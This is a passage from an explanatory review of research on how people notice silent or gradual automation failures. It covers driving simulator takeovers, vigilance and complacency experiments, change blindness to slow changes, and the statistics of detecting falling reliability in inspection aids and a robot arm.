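The short trials also cut off some of the slowest responses. Participants took over before the end in 85.6 per cent of the analysed trials. The mildest failure would have taken 19.5 seconds to carry the car out of its lane, but participants had at most 10 seconds to respond because failures began at least 5 seconds into a trial. The average reaction time to that failure, estimated from the fitted line, was about 12 seconds. The researchers' statistical method allowed for the cut-off, but it could not show whether some drivers would have missed the drift altogether.

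The experiment also did not vary the speed of onset separately from the size of the fault. Every bias reached full strength in half a second, and the milder failures were slow because the bias was small. A bias that grew over several minutes might produce different results.

### From small delays to unsafe outcomes

In half of the trials, participants also had to listen for target letters in a stream of letters, press a button when they heard one and keep count. This memory task reduced the average margin by only about 0.1 seconds and increased the spread by about 10 per cent. Drivers doing it corrected later and less firmly, turning the wheel about 12 per cent less for a given margin.

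Small changes in the average can matter a good deal for the slowest responses. Mole and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate many drivers and counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained. For failures that gave the driver 2 seconds, the model predicted unsafe takeovers in 1.3 per cent of cases without the memory task and 4.4 per cent with it. For failures that gave more than 4 seconds, the figures were about 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.

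The predicted risk stopped falling once failures were mild enough. The researchers suspected that this came from the model, which assumes that responses keep getting more variable without limit.

They considered the predictions a best case, because the participants met a failure in every trial and had no traffic around them. Surprise might add another second to the response. With that delay, the model predicts that more than three-quarters of cars would leave the lane if the automation stopped steering on a typical British rural or motorway bend, where drivers would have 1.6 or 2.7 seconds in total. The same delay would be less dangerous in milder failures, and in the mildest standard failure it would still leave an average margin of 2.8 seconds.

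### Cruise control that does not brake

Drivers also respond more slowly to milder failures when the automation fails to brake. In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019), 49 people followed a van at 100 kilometres an hour in a moving simulator in Gothenburg. They drove first with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and leaves the braking to the driver, and then with adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car to keep its distance. The van braked six times on each drive. On the second drive, the adaptive system failed without warning to respond to the third and sixth braking events.

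With either system, drivers braked later when the van slowed more gently. They also braked later when the adaptive system failed than when they had ordinary cruise control and knew they had to brake themselves. Drivers responded faster to the second failure than to the first, presumably because they had learned not to rely on the system.

The researchers compared two explanations for the delay with adaptive cruise control. Both assume that drivers respond to looming, the growth of the van's image as the car approaches it, and brake when the accumulated error reaches a threshold. In the first model, the error is the difference between the looming that drivers see and what they would expect if the system were braking properly. Early looming therefore adds little error, because drivers expect some of it. In the second model, all looming counts as error, but the error accumulates more slowly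 because supervising automation has made the driver less alert.

Neither model was clearly better. The second fitted the spread of braking times better, but only after the researchers re-estimated how fast evidence accumulates, cutting the rate to a third of its value for ordinary cruise control. The first predicted the average delay without this adjustment. It also agreed better with the drivers' own accounts, since 27 of the 49 said the system's failure to brake as they expected had alerted them.

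Another nine drivers said they had noticed no failure. They had apparently braked for the van without realising that the automation should have done so. The analysis of braking times still covered all 49 drivers. Most studies would count these nine drivers' braking times as detection times, even though they had detected the hazard rather than the failure.

The researchers analysed when drivers braked rather than how much room they had left, so the experiment gives less direct evidence about safety than Mole and colleagues' does. In the braking events with a failure, a car travelling at a constant 100 kilometres an hour would have hit the van after roughly 6.8 seconds when the van braked most gently and 5.9 seconds when it braked hardest. The van's gentler braking therefore gave drivers less than a second more, which a modest delay in responding could have used up.

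### Straight roads and bends

*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) compares speed and safety more directly ("NDRTs" are non-driving-related tasks). Thirty drivers travelled along a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour, and each experienced 12 failures in which the automation handed back full control without an alarm. A dashboard symbol changed, and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees. Half of the failures happened on straight sections and half on gentle bends.

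| Road | Average takeover time | Cars that left the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.41 seconds | 18 |
| Bend | 1.52 seconds | 32 |

Drivers took over almost a second sooner on bends than on straight roads but left the lane more often, so takeover time alone would wrongly suggest that bends were safer. A car that stops steering on a bend soon points visibly the wrong way, which makes the failure easier to notice but also harder to correct. On a straight road, the same failure is less obvious and less urgent.

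*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes another simulator experiment, in which the automation reached its steering limit on a bend. Steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, but all 32 drivers entered the oncoming lane.

Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time, even if they don't have to detect anything. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles, mostly about cars that ask the driver to take over. Longer time budgets generally led to slower takeovers and better outcomes, although the benefit disappeared when the budget became unnecessarily long. Since an explicit request removes most of the detection problem, the slower responses must largely reflect how drivers use the time they have. This could also explain part of the delay in silent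 failures.

### Where the extra time stops helping

Slower responses to milder failures need not make driving less safe, because milder failures also give drivers more time to respond. But the best evidence for this comes from drivers who were watching the road and could see its edges as a fixed reference. It also rests on the assumption that the edge of the lane is the nearest danger.

Distraction removes the first of these conditions. In some of Louw and colleagues' drives, people also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. They took about 0.7 seconds longer to take over with this task, and 35 of the 50 lane departures happened in those drives. Mole and colleagues used a purely auditory task, which leaves the eyes free and so probably understates the effect of using a phone.

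A short glance away can still be less dangerous in a mild failure. If a driver looked down for 4 seconds just as the failure began, the car would already be out of its lane in Mole and colleagues' most severe standard failure, but in the mildest it would have more than 5 seconds left before leaving the lane. A glance of 10 seconds would be too long in either case. The gentler drift also jolts the driver less, so it is less likely to cut the glance short. Long glances may become more common with experience. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier four-week trial in which drivers using automated lane centring were more likely to take their eyes and hands off driving later in the trial.

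Recent experiments have mostly varied the driver's situation rather than the severity of the failure. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* that drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers responded before the car crossed the lane boundary.

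Hands-free drivers can respond much faster than that. In Witt, Raisch and colleagues' *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, a BMW study on roads in Phoenix, Arizona, drivers responded to sudden lane drifts in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. But a safety driver triggered the drifts only when the participant was attentive, so these times are weak evidence of how quickly someone who has stopped watching would respond. The production system fades out its steering force slowly to make such errors easier to control. This gradual loss of steering should help an attentive driver but could be harder for a distracted one to feel.

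The extra time can also disappear if something is closer than the edge of the lane. Suppose a cyclist is riding half a metre to the side of the car's intended path in Mole and colleagues' experiment. By the same rough calculation as in the table, the car would reach the cyclist after 5.1 seconds in the mildest standard failure, before the average driver took over at 5.8 seconds. In the most severe, the driver would take over about a quarter of a second before reaching the cyclist, which is probably also too late. Drivers might watch the gap more closely with a cyclist there, but they could not count on having as much time as they would before reaching the lane edge.

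A hazard can also arise without the car drifting. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated automation fails to detect a motorcyclist while overtaking and steers across the rider's path. A driver who waits for the car to approach the edge of its lane could miss the danger.

Warnings may come too late to help. In a test of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that requests to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane, while drivers need an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond. To respond in time, the driver would have to notice the drift without a warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), which tests displays meant to help drivers do this, notes that few researchers have tested such aids.

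## Laboratory studies of vigilance and change blindness

Pilots and drivers in simulators encounter a failure every few seconds or minutes, so they have good reason to keep looking for one. People who supervise real automation may wait months. Psychologists have studied two difficulties that matter more in that setting. People become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch, and they can miss large changes in plain view when nothing draws their attention to them. Research on missed changes also compares slow and sudden changes that end at the same point, which most of the simulator studies did not do.

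### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began missing them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reduced the job to a simple test and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Observers watched a pointer step round a blank clock face once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and the observer had to press a key.

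Over a two-hour watch, observers missed 15.7 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 25.8 in the second, 26.8 in the third and 28.0 in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and most of it had happened by the end of the first hour. Observers who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests did not show it, so it came from the length of the watch rather than poor eyesight or lack of skill.

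An observer may miss more signals for two different reasons. Sensitivity may fall, so that double jumps become harder to tell from ordinary ones, or the observer may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before pressing the key.

Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion for responding by counting false alarms as well as hits. It assumes that the observer's impression of a jump's size varies a little, even between identical jumps, and that the observer presses the key when an impression exceeds the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of a double jump and an ordinary one, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is measured from the average impression of an ordinary jump. The table uses Mackworth's miss rates for the first and last half-hours, with invented numbers of false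 alarms.

| | Double jumps caught | False alarms in half an hour | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 84.3% | 18 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Last half-hour, if sensitivity fell | 72.0% | 18 | 2.91 | 2.33 |
| Last half-hour, if the criterion rose | 72.0% | 5 | 3.33 | 2.75 |

The hit rate is the same in the last two rows, so the two changes can be told apart only by the false alarms. But people in vigilance experiments often make so few false alarms that a real fall is hard to measure. For example, a drop from one in the first half-hour to none in the last is consistent with almost any explanation.

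Researchers still disagree about why detection declines during long periods of monitoring. For decades, many held that sensitivity falls when signals come in a rapid stream and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard, while other tasks mainly make people more cautious about reporting a signal. In *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016), Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this view, arguing that false-alarm rates close to zero can make a change of criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani concluded that changes in sensitivity and criterion both contribute, along with lapses in which the observer briefly stops taking in the display.

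Researchers also disagree about why detection declines during a watch. Some argue that watching is hard work and gradually uses up a limited mental capacity, in which case a more demanding watch should produce a steeper decline. Others argue that watching is so dull that people's minds wander, in which case a less demanding watch should produce the steeper decline.

### Complacency about automation

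Mackworth's observers had only one task, whereas most people who supervise automation have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave 24 people a simplified flying task on a computer. They steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and usually corrected any that went out of range. When it did not, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

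For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, at either 9 or 14 of every 16 malfunctions corrected. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation noticed only 33 per cent of its failures, compared with 82 per cent for those whose automation varied. Constant reliability therefore seems to have discouraged people from checking, even when that reliability was low.

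*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) develops a questionnaire on complacency and reviews the research that followed. It describes complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones. In the 1993 experiment, the automation's reliability made no difference to people who had only the gauges to watch. In later eye-tracking studies, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two research teams moved that part to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem.

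"Complacency" may be an unfair word, because it suggests a fault of character. If automation rarely fails and other work is pressing, checking it less often is a sensible use of time. Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers therefore argue that people are complacent only if they check less often than an ideal monitor would, whether or not they miss a failure. Researchers have found complacency in experts as well as novices, so training does not seem to fully prevent it.

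Frequent failures also teach people to expect more of them. To get closer to real supervision, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. People with other tasks missed the failure more often than people who only watched the gauges, and they did worse when it came late. The vigilance decrement therefore applies to automation failures as well as to the movements of a clock hand, even within half an hour.

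A recent experiment suggests that people also learn to wait for automation to show them where to look. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, had 192 people manage simulated air traffic in which the automation failed once. One kind of automation highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, but left the person to resolve the conflicts. Another kind resolved conflicts itself, and some participants had both.

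When the automation that resolved conflicts failed, participants who also had working highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlights, and fewer of them missed the failure. But when the highlights failed, people missed the failure more often than those who had only the resolving automation. The share who missed it was 15 percentage points higher when both kinds of automation failed together, and 42 points higher among people who had only highlights. A missing highlight is a passive failure, like the autopilot that stopped responding in Vreuls and colleagues' simulator. Nothing appears on the screen, so a person who has come to rely on highlights has no reason to search.

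### Brief signals and lasting failures

Vigilance experiments use brief signals, so their results apply only indirectly to slow failures. In Mackworth's clock test, an observer who missed a double jump of the pointer could not check for it afterward. When a failure develops over an hour, the operator's attention may already have declined, but the failure stays visible and the operator has many chances to notice it.

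The benefit of having several chances to notice a failure depends on why people miss signals. Suppose a monitor misses a clearly visible deviation on 28 per cent of looks because of random lapses. If the looks are independent, the chance of missing it three times in a row is about 2 per cent, so lapses should do much less harm when the failure persists.

A stricter criterion is harder to overcome by looking again, because it applies to every look. In the table above, the criterion rose by 0.42 standard deviations, so a monitor who judged one reading at a time would react only after roughly that much more deviation. That would take another 42 readings if the failure grew by 0.01 standard deviations per reading and about 420 if it grew by 0.001, but the extra deviation would be the same. This part of the vigilance decrement therefore supports the claim that people notice slow failures later,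 but not that slow failures deviate further before anyone notices them.

Complacency is more serious because it makes people check less often. If someone has stopped checking the gauge, a gradual failure gives them no extra chances to notice it, and people are most likely to stop after the automation has been steady for a long time. In the experiments above, the automation missed separate malfunctions, each easy to see on a gauge. Judging whether the automation as a whole is becoming less reliable is a different task.

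### Missing changes in plain view

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change that is plainly visible once someone points it out. In the usual demonstration, the flicker method, a computer alternates between two versions of a photograph that differ in one respect, such as the colour of a coat. *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions* (David, Laloyaux and colleagues, 2006) describes a version in which each picture appears for 240 milliseconds, followed by an 80-millisecond blank. A full cycle takes about two-thirds of a second and repeats until the viewer finds the difference, which may take dozens of cycles. Without the blank, viewers usually see the change at once.

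For some time, researchers assumed that change blindness required an interruption, such as a blank, a blink, an eye movement or a cut in a film. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested that assumption by making the changes slow. They turned pairs of photographs into 12-second films that dissolved smoothly from one picture to the other. In some films an object, such as a chimney, faded in or out, and in others something changed colour. Viewers knew that something would change and were trying to find it. The last frame stayed on the screen until they clicked where they thought the change had been.

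Other viewers saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a quarter-second blank, then the second picture. A control group saw the second picture replace the first instantly, with no blank. David and colleagues later ran the same three kinds of trial with photographs of actors, one of whom changed from a neutral expression to an emotional one. The most recent comparison, by Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, used cartoons in which a large central object or surface changed colour over either 16 seconds or one second.

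| Experiment | What changed | Noticed when gradual | Noticed across a blank | Noticed when sudden, with no blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simons and colleagues | Object appeared or vanished | 64% | 57% | 97% |
| Simons and colleagues | Colour | 31% | 41% | 92% |
| David and colleagues | Facial expression | About 15% | About three times the gradual rate | 84% |
| Frey and colleagues | Colour, yellow to orange | 0% | Not tested | Nearly 80% |

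Unlike most of the simulator studies, these experiments made the slow and sudden versions of each change equally large by the end, because both finished in exactly the same picture. Viewers in the first two studies could also look at the final picture for as long as they liked. They still noticed far fewer of the slow changes than the sudden ones, which suggests that slowness itself can hide a change.

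Simons and colleagues' detection rates for gradual changes are probably too high, because some viewers guessed correctly. People who saw only one picture and tried to predict which object would change colour were right 20 per cent of the time. If viewers who had seen no change guessed equally well, only about 14 per cent of the gradual colour changes were actually seen, compared with about 26 per cent of those across a blank. The 14 per cent figure is close to David and colleagues' 15 per cent, which excludes guesses.

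Objects that faded in or out were easier to spot than objects that changed color, possibly because of a flaw in the films. A half-faded chimney is transparent, which looks odd in a photograph, whereas a coat turning from red to purple looks normal throughout. Real failures can also look odd partway through or normal throughout. For example, a gauge that drifts from one normal reading to another shows only plausible readings along the way.

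The zero in the last row comes from cartoons chosen for their difficulty. Frey and colleagues first tested 55 cartoons on 923 people, who noticed 12 per cent of the slow colour changes. For the comparison with a one-second change, which was easy to notice, they chose three cartoons whose slow change none of the 50 viewers had noticed. A new group would probably notice some of these changes, but in a later experiment with no quick changes to distract them, 58 people noticed only 4 of 174 slow changes.

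Viewers did not get much better with practice. In another of these experiments, 82 people each watched five cartoons and described any changes after each one. Only three people noticed a slow change, and none of them noticed a second one. David and colleagues saw some sign of improvement over the session, but their viewers knew the changes would be gradual.

### Why sudden changes draw attention

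A sudden change on a screen produces a local transient, which is a large difference between one moment and the next, confined to one spot. Vision is very sensitive to these transients, which resemble the signal from a moving object, and they tend to draw attention automatically. Simons and Rensink (2004) attribute change blindness to the failure of these signals to draw attention.

A blank screen keeps the change from drawing attention because the whole picture disappears and returns, which creates transients everywhere. Viewers can also miss a change that nothing covers. In a variant of the flicker method, a few patches appear on the picture at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windscreen. The changed object stays visible throughout, and a viewer who knows where to look can see it change, but the patches draw attention elsewhere and many viewers miss it.

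A slow change produces almost no transient. Simons and colleagues' films had 144 frames, so each frame contained less than 1 per cent of the change. People who happened to be attending to the right area could see the change taking place, but it was too weak to attract the attention of anyone looking at something else.

Change blindness is thus mostly a failure to direct attention, so an abrupt system failure is easy to notice only at the moment it happens. If the person monitoring the system is looking at another screen, the failure is like a change across a blank. In the photographs, people found those changes only somewhat more often than gradual ones, or no more often. Viewers of faces, however, found about three times as many changes across a blank as gradual ones. An abrupt failure can jolt an aircraft or set off an alarm, but one that only changes a number on a screen is easier to notice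 than a slow failure only briefly, if at all.

Partway through a pilot study for the gradual colour films, one volunteer began to study the first frame, close her eyes until the film ended, and compare the last frame with what she remembered. Simons and colleagues suggest that most viewers did not memorise the picture because they trusted any visible change to catch their attention, whereas viewers who expected a blank knew they would have to remember it. If so, people watching a continuous display may feel sure they would have seen any change, and so be less careful than people who check it occasionally.

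### What people remember of a slow change

Without a transient, people can notice a slow change only by comparing the present with a memory of the past. Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, found that this memory can be updated as the change proceeds. They showed people a scene and rotated the viewpoint by 1 degree with each new view. *Action blindness in response to gradual changes* (Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans, 2010) describes this method and reports that half of the viewers were still unaware of any change after a total rotation of 48 degrees.

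Unlike in the dissolving films, a 1.5-second blank separated each view from the next, so the experiment tested many small jumps rather than one smooth drift. This is closer to how people usually supervise a machine, glancing at it now and then between other things.

When viewers had missed a rotation of 20 or 30 degrees, Hollingworth and Henderson switched the scene back to the first view in a single step. Most viewers saw this change clearly, even though it was as large as the one they had missed and also came after a blank. They evidently remembered the recent views well enough to tell them from the original, but had come to accept the rotated scene as the one they started with. This is good evidence that human observers have a moving baseline.

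Another experiment, reported in *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024), complicates this account. The researchers showed people one of the slow colour changes, covered the coloured area, and then revealed it again in a colour from the start, middle or end of the change. Viewers had to say whether this colour matched the one they had seen just before the area was covered. Some covers were plain grey, which leaves brief visual memories intact, while others were detailed cartoon pictures, which disrupt them.

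After a grey cover, viewers accepted the final colour more often than the first. They had a precise memory of the last few moments, and new frames had kept overwriting it. After a cartoon cover, they accepted the first, middle and last colours about equally often but reliably rejected a colour from the opposite side of the colour wheel. Their memory after the cartoon was stable but too vague to distinguish yellow from orange.

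Viewers therefore seem to have had an exact reference that changed with the display and a coarse one that stayed fixed. Neither would have revealed the change, even if viewers had tried to compare them. The researchers point out that this can be tested, because viewers should begin to notice a slow change once it is large enough for the coarse memory to register.

The earlier cartoons provide weak evidence of this. People noticed fewer slow changes between neighbouring colours, such as yellow and orange, than between distant ones, such as blue and yellow. Detection rates ranged from almost zero for the hardest combination to about a quarter for the easiest. If a person judges by appearance alone, a slow deviation would then have to grow large enough to differ from a coarse memory, while a sudden change only has to be large enough to produce a noticeable transient. That would support the stronger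 claim about gradual failures, since the slow deviation would be larger when the person noticed it. But a coarse memory that stays fixed would still limit how far a drift could go unnoticed, whereas a baseline that moved completely with the drift would not.

People can also respond to a slow change without noticing it. Berberian and colleagues asked students to reproduce a pattern of 12 dots 16 times. In some groups the pattern turned by 2 degrees each time, for a total of 30 degrees. The results showed a dissociation between awareness of the change and adaptation to it. The paper also describes an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which people drew a line on a screen without seeing their hands. The computer bent the displayed line, and people corrected for the distortion so that the line looked straight. Unless the distortion was surprisingly large, they did not notice that their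 hands were moving off to one side.

The Delft pilots who held off the effects of ice without realising it seem to have adapted in much the same way.

### Combat screens and cockpit modes

Photographs and cartoons differ greatly from control room displays, so researchers have looked for change blindness on working displays. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events on a Combat Information Display* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004), people tracked aircraft and ships on a simulated naval display while also working on another screen. Important changes could happen on the naval display while they were busy with the other screen, and when they looked back, they often needed more than one attempt to identify what had changed.

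Looking away to the second screen hid changes in the same way as the blank in the flicker method. The changes were sudden, so the experiment did not test slow failures. But it showed how ordinary work can hide an abrupt change, because a person using two screens can look at only one at a time.

On many airliners, a green box appears for about ten seconds around the name of an autopilot mode when the mode changes. Pilots often miss the box, even though designers deliberately made it appear suddenly, which should create the kind of transient that draws attention. In *Why Pilots Miss the Green Box* (2004), Nikolic, Orr and Sarter found that people busy with another visual task were more likely to miss such a box when it was similar in colour to its surroundings or when other parts of the display were moving.

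The many moving numbers and pointers on a cockpit display produce transients of their own, which compete with an abrupt signal much as the mud splashes competed with the changes in the photographs. The half-second chime and the missing letters on Flight 401, and the small "DR" on the *Royal Majesty*, had to compete with similar activity. All three involved a quick change, so announcing a slow failure abruptly will not be enough if the signal is too weak for its setting.

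Expectation also matters on realistic displays. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, an analysis of 35 studies, examined how often pilots in flight simulators missed very rare events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Miss rates depended strongly on whether the pilots expected the event and on where it appeared. They also depended on whether pilots were using a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a tunnel to fly through. The viewers of the dissolving films, by contrast, expected a change in every trial.

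### Picture viewers and trained monitors

A pilot or plant operator knows which values matter, but someone looking at a photograph of a street does not know whether to watch the chimney, the car or the sky. Experiments with pictures could therefore underestimate how well operators notice changes. *Demystifying visual awareness* makes a related point about a well-known film in which a woman's scarf disappears between two shots. Viewers who do not know to look for such errors are following the scene, so they may miss a change close to where they are looking. Simons and Rensink also note that people find changes faster when the changed item is central to the meaning of the scene.

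Knowing where to look does not ensure that people notice a gradual change. When David and colleagues asked five people to describe the photographs, their descriptions centred on the faces and their expressions, yet other viewers missed about 85 per cent of the gradual changes in expression. The colour changes in the cartoons covered a large area in the middle of the picture. In one version, viewers had to fix their eyes on a central mark at the beginning and end of each film, and only one person in 50 noticed any of the five slow changes.

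The more important difference is probably in what people have to remember. "Ten thousand feet" is easier to remember than a shade of yellow, and it stays the same however slowly the altimeter moves. Simons and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why viewers did better with objects than with colours. They note that whether a chimney is present is a simple fact to remember, while a colour can take many values. They give this comparison little weight because the objects were also somewhat larger.

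Trained monitors with an exact and correct reference do much better than the picture viewers. Beringer and Harris's pilots, for example, recovered from a slow pitch drift after only a small deviation when their attitude indicator was correct. The missed 48-degree rotation is therefore a poor basis for predicting that pilots will fail to notice a slow bank on a working instrument that they are checking.

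But much of what could warn someone monitoring a system has no marked value and is not part of the usual scan, such as the turned control wheel that the captain of Flight 006 overlooked. Pilots know that the wheel's position can matter, but few know exactly where it should be at a given moment. The picture experiments are a reasonable guide to what trained people will miss when they rely on such cues, or on anything they judge by its general look, sound or feel.

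They may even overestimate detection in these cases. The viewers had one picture to look at, searched it for less than half a minute, and knew that it might change. An operator six hours into a shift has many displays, other work to do and little expectation of a failure. The experiments on vigilance and complacency suggest that each of these differences makes detection worse, but they used brief signals, and the experiments on gradual change used short viewing periods. A better test would have trained operators monitor their own displays for a full shift while one unmarked value moved to the same final level, suddenly for some and over several hours for others.

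## Experiments on slow declines in reliability and conduct

When an inspection system that used to make 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions starts making 15, the new mistakes look just like the old ones. No instrument shows the higher error rate the way an altimeter shows a pilot a wrong altitude, so a supervisor can discover it only by checking individual decisions and keeping some sort of count. Slow declines in human conduct are similarly hard to detect, because an auditor reviewing a series of slightly generous figures may never see one that looks clearly worse than the one before.

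### How many outputs a supervisor has to check

Sequential detection works for outputs that are simply right or wrong as well as for instrument readings. Suppose the error rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent. A wrong output is then 1.5 times as likely as before, and a right one about 0.94 times as likely. If the observer knows both rates and scores each output by the logarithm of its ratio, the average gain per output after the rise is

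0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.0122.

An observer who waits until the evidence favours a decline by 100 to 1 needs a total log-likelihood ratio of ln 100, or about 4.6, which takes about 376 checked outputs on average. If the error rate rises to 20 per cent instead, detection takes about 104 outputs.

The table shows the results of the same method for gradual declines, assuming the observer knows in advance how the decline will unfold. Extra errors are those above the system's baseline error rate of 10 per cent.

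| Rise in the error rate | Checked outputs before detection | Error rate by then | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20%, sudden | 104 | 20% | 10 |
| 10% to 15%, sudden | 376 | 15% | 19 |
| 10% to 15%, evenly over 1,000 outputs | About 1,030 | 15% | 27 |
| 10% to 15%, evenly over 5,000 outputs | About 2,980 | 13% | 44 |

When the observer detects the slowest decline, the error rate has risen by only 3 points, less than at detection of the sudden rise to 15 per cent, but the system has by then made more than twice as many extra errors. Every faulty phone that passes inspection is a separate loss, whereas an aircraft that has been 100 feet too low for an hour is not necessarily worse off than one that has been too low for a minute. When harm adds up, as it does with the phones, a slow decline can do more damage than a sudden one of the same final size, even with an ideal observer.

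Real supervisors will usually do worse than these figures suggest. Someone who checks only one output in ten would detect the sudden rise to 15 per cent after about 3,760 outputs, by which time the system would have made about 190 extra errors. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the original error rate exactly. An estimate of 10 per cent based on 60 outputs would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the rise itself.

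### Small losses in an inspection aid

Tan, Xu and Ma tested whether people notice small drops in an automated aid's reliability in *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* (2026). Sixty people looked for scratches on smartphone screens with an aid that was right either 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Each person completed 12 scenarios, which began with at least 60 training trials that showed the aid's normal reliability. In the next 100 trials, its reliability was either unchanged or lower by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become less reliable overall.

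People reported larger drops in reliability sooner and more accurately. When the aid started at 90 per cent reliability, their reports came later but were more accurate than when it started at 75 per cent.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same data in a second paper, *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, to estimate how large a loss of reliability had to be before half of the participants would report it. After 100 trials, this threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75 per cent and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90. Taken alone, these thresholds suggest that people monitor a less reliable aid better. The published curves also show the probability that a typical participant would report a failure at each size of loss, including zero.

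| Initial reliability | Report with no loss | Report with a 5-point loss | Report with a 10-point loss | Loss at which half report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% | 4.6 points |

The threshold was lower for the aid that started at 75 per cent, largely because people were more willing to report a failure whether or not there was one. But they were better at telling a loss from no loss when the aid started at 90 per cent. A loss of 4.5 points from 90 per cent multiplied the odds of a report by ten, while a loss of 7.4 points was needed for the same increase from 75 per cent.

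Part of that difference is statistical, because a few extra mistakes stand out less when there are already many. If the error rate rises from 25 to 30 per cent, the ideal observer needs about 720 outputs to reach odds of 100 to 1, compared with 376 for a rise from 10 to 15 per cent.

The thresholds fell as the watch went on. After 20 trials they were 18 and 16 points, larger than any loss in the experiment, so these figures are extrapolations. The thresholds would have fallen even if people had become no better at telling a loss from none, because each report counted for the rest of the scenario and false reports accumulated along with correct ones. With the 75 per cent aid, the chance of a false report rose from under 2 per cent after 20 trials to 31 per cent after 100. Tan and colleagues found no clear evidence that the size of the loss mattered more as the watch went on.

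Participants differed widely in how readily they reported failures. In scenarios where the 75 per cent aid had not changed, someone one standard deviation readier than average to report a failure would have given a false report about three-quarters of the time. Someone one standard deviation less ready than average would have done so about 6 per cent of the time.

Many correct reports must also have rested on weak evidence. When the aid's reliability fell from 90 to 85 per cent, the evidence from 100 trials would typically favour a decline by only about 3 to 1, yet a typical participant reported a decline more than half the time. That was not unreasonable, since two-thirds of the scenarios included a loss of reliability, but the same evidence would not justify a report where declines are rare.

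The experiment varied the size of the loss but not its speed. Each scenario had a single level of loss, apparently from the first of the 100 trials, so the results concern small sudden declines. They show how hard it is to notice lower reliability, but not whether a gradual decline to the same level would be even harder to notice.

### Quick judgments about a robot

People can be hasty even when the changes are much larger. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 20 students watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, handling one object every four seconds. The robot put 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them in the correct bin. Once a student felt sure how reliable it was, they pressed a button, and the robot either switched instantly to one of the other levels or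 stayed the same. The student then signalled when they noticed a change and again when they felt confident about the new level, and finally said whether reliability had gone up, gone down or not changed.

| Change in reliability | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 25 points | 48% |
| 50 points | 67% |

When nothing had changed, students did little better than random guessing among the three answers, which would be right about a third of the time. They first responded after a median of about 16 seconds, or four or five objects, with no clear difference by size of change.

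Students had typically seen only five to seven objects by the time they felt confident. The ideal observer would need about 32 objects to reach odds of 100 to 1 for a drop from 75 to 50 per cent, and about eight for a drop from 75 to 25 per cent. Students who took longer to decide were right more often, which suggests that at least some of the errors came from stopping too soon.

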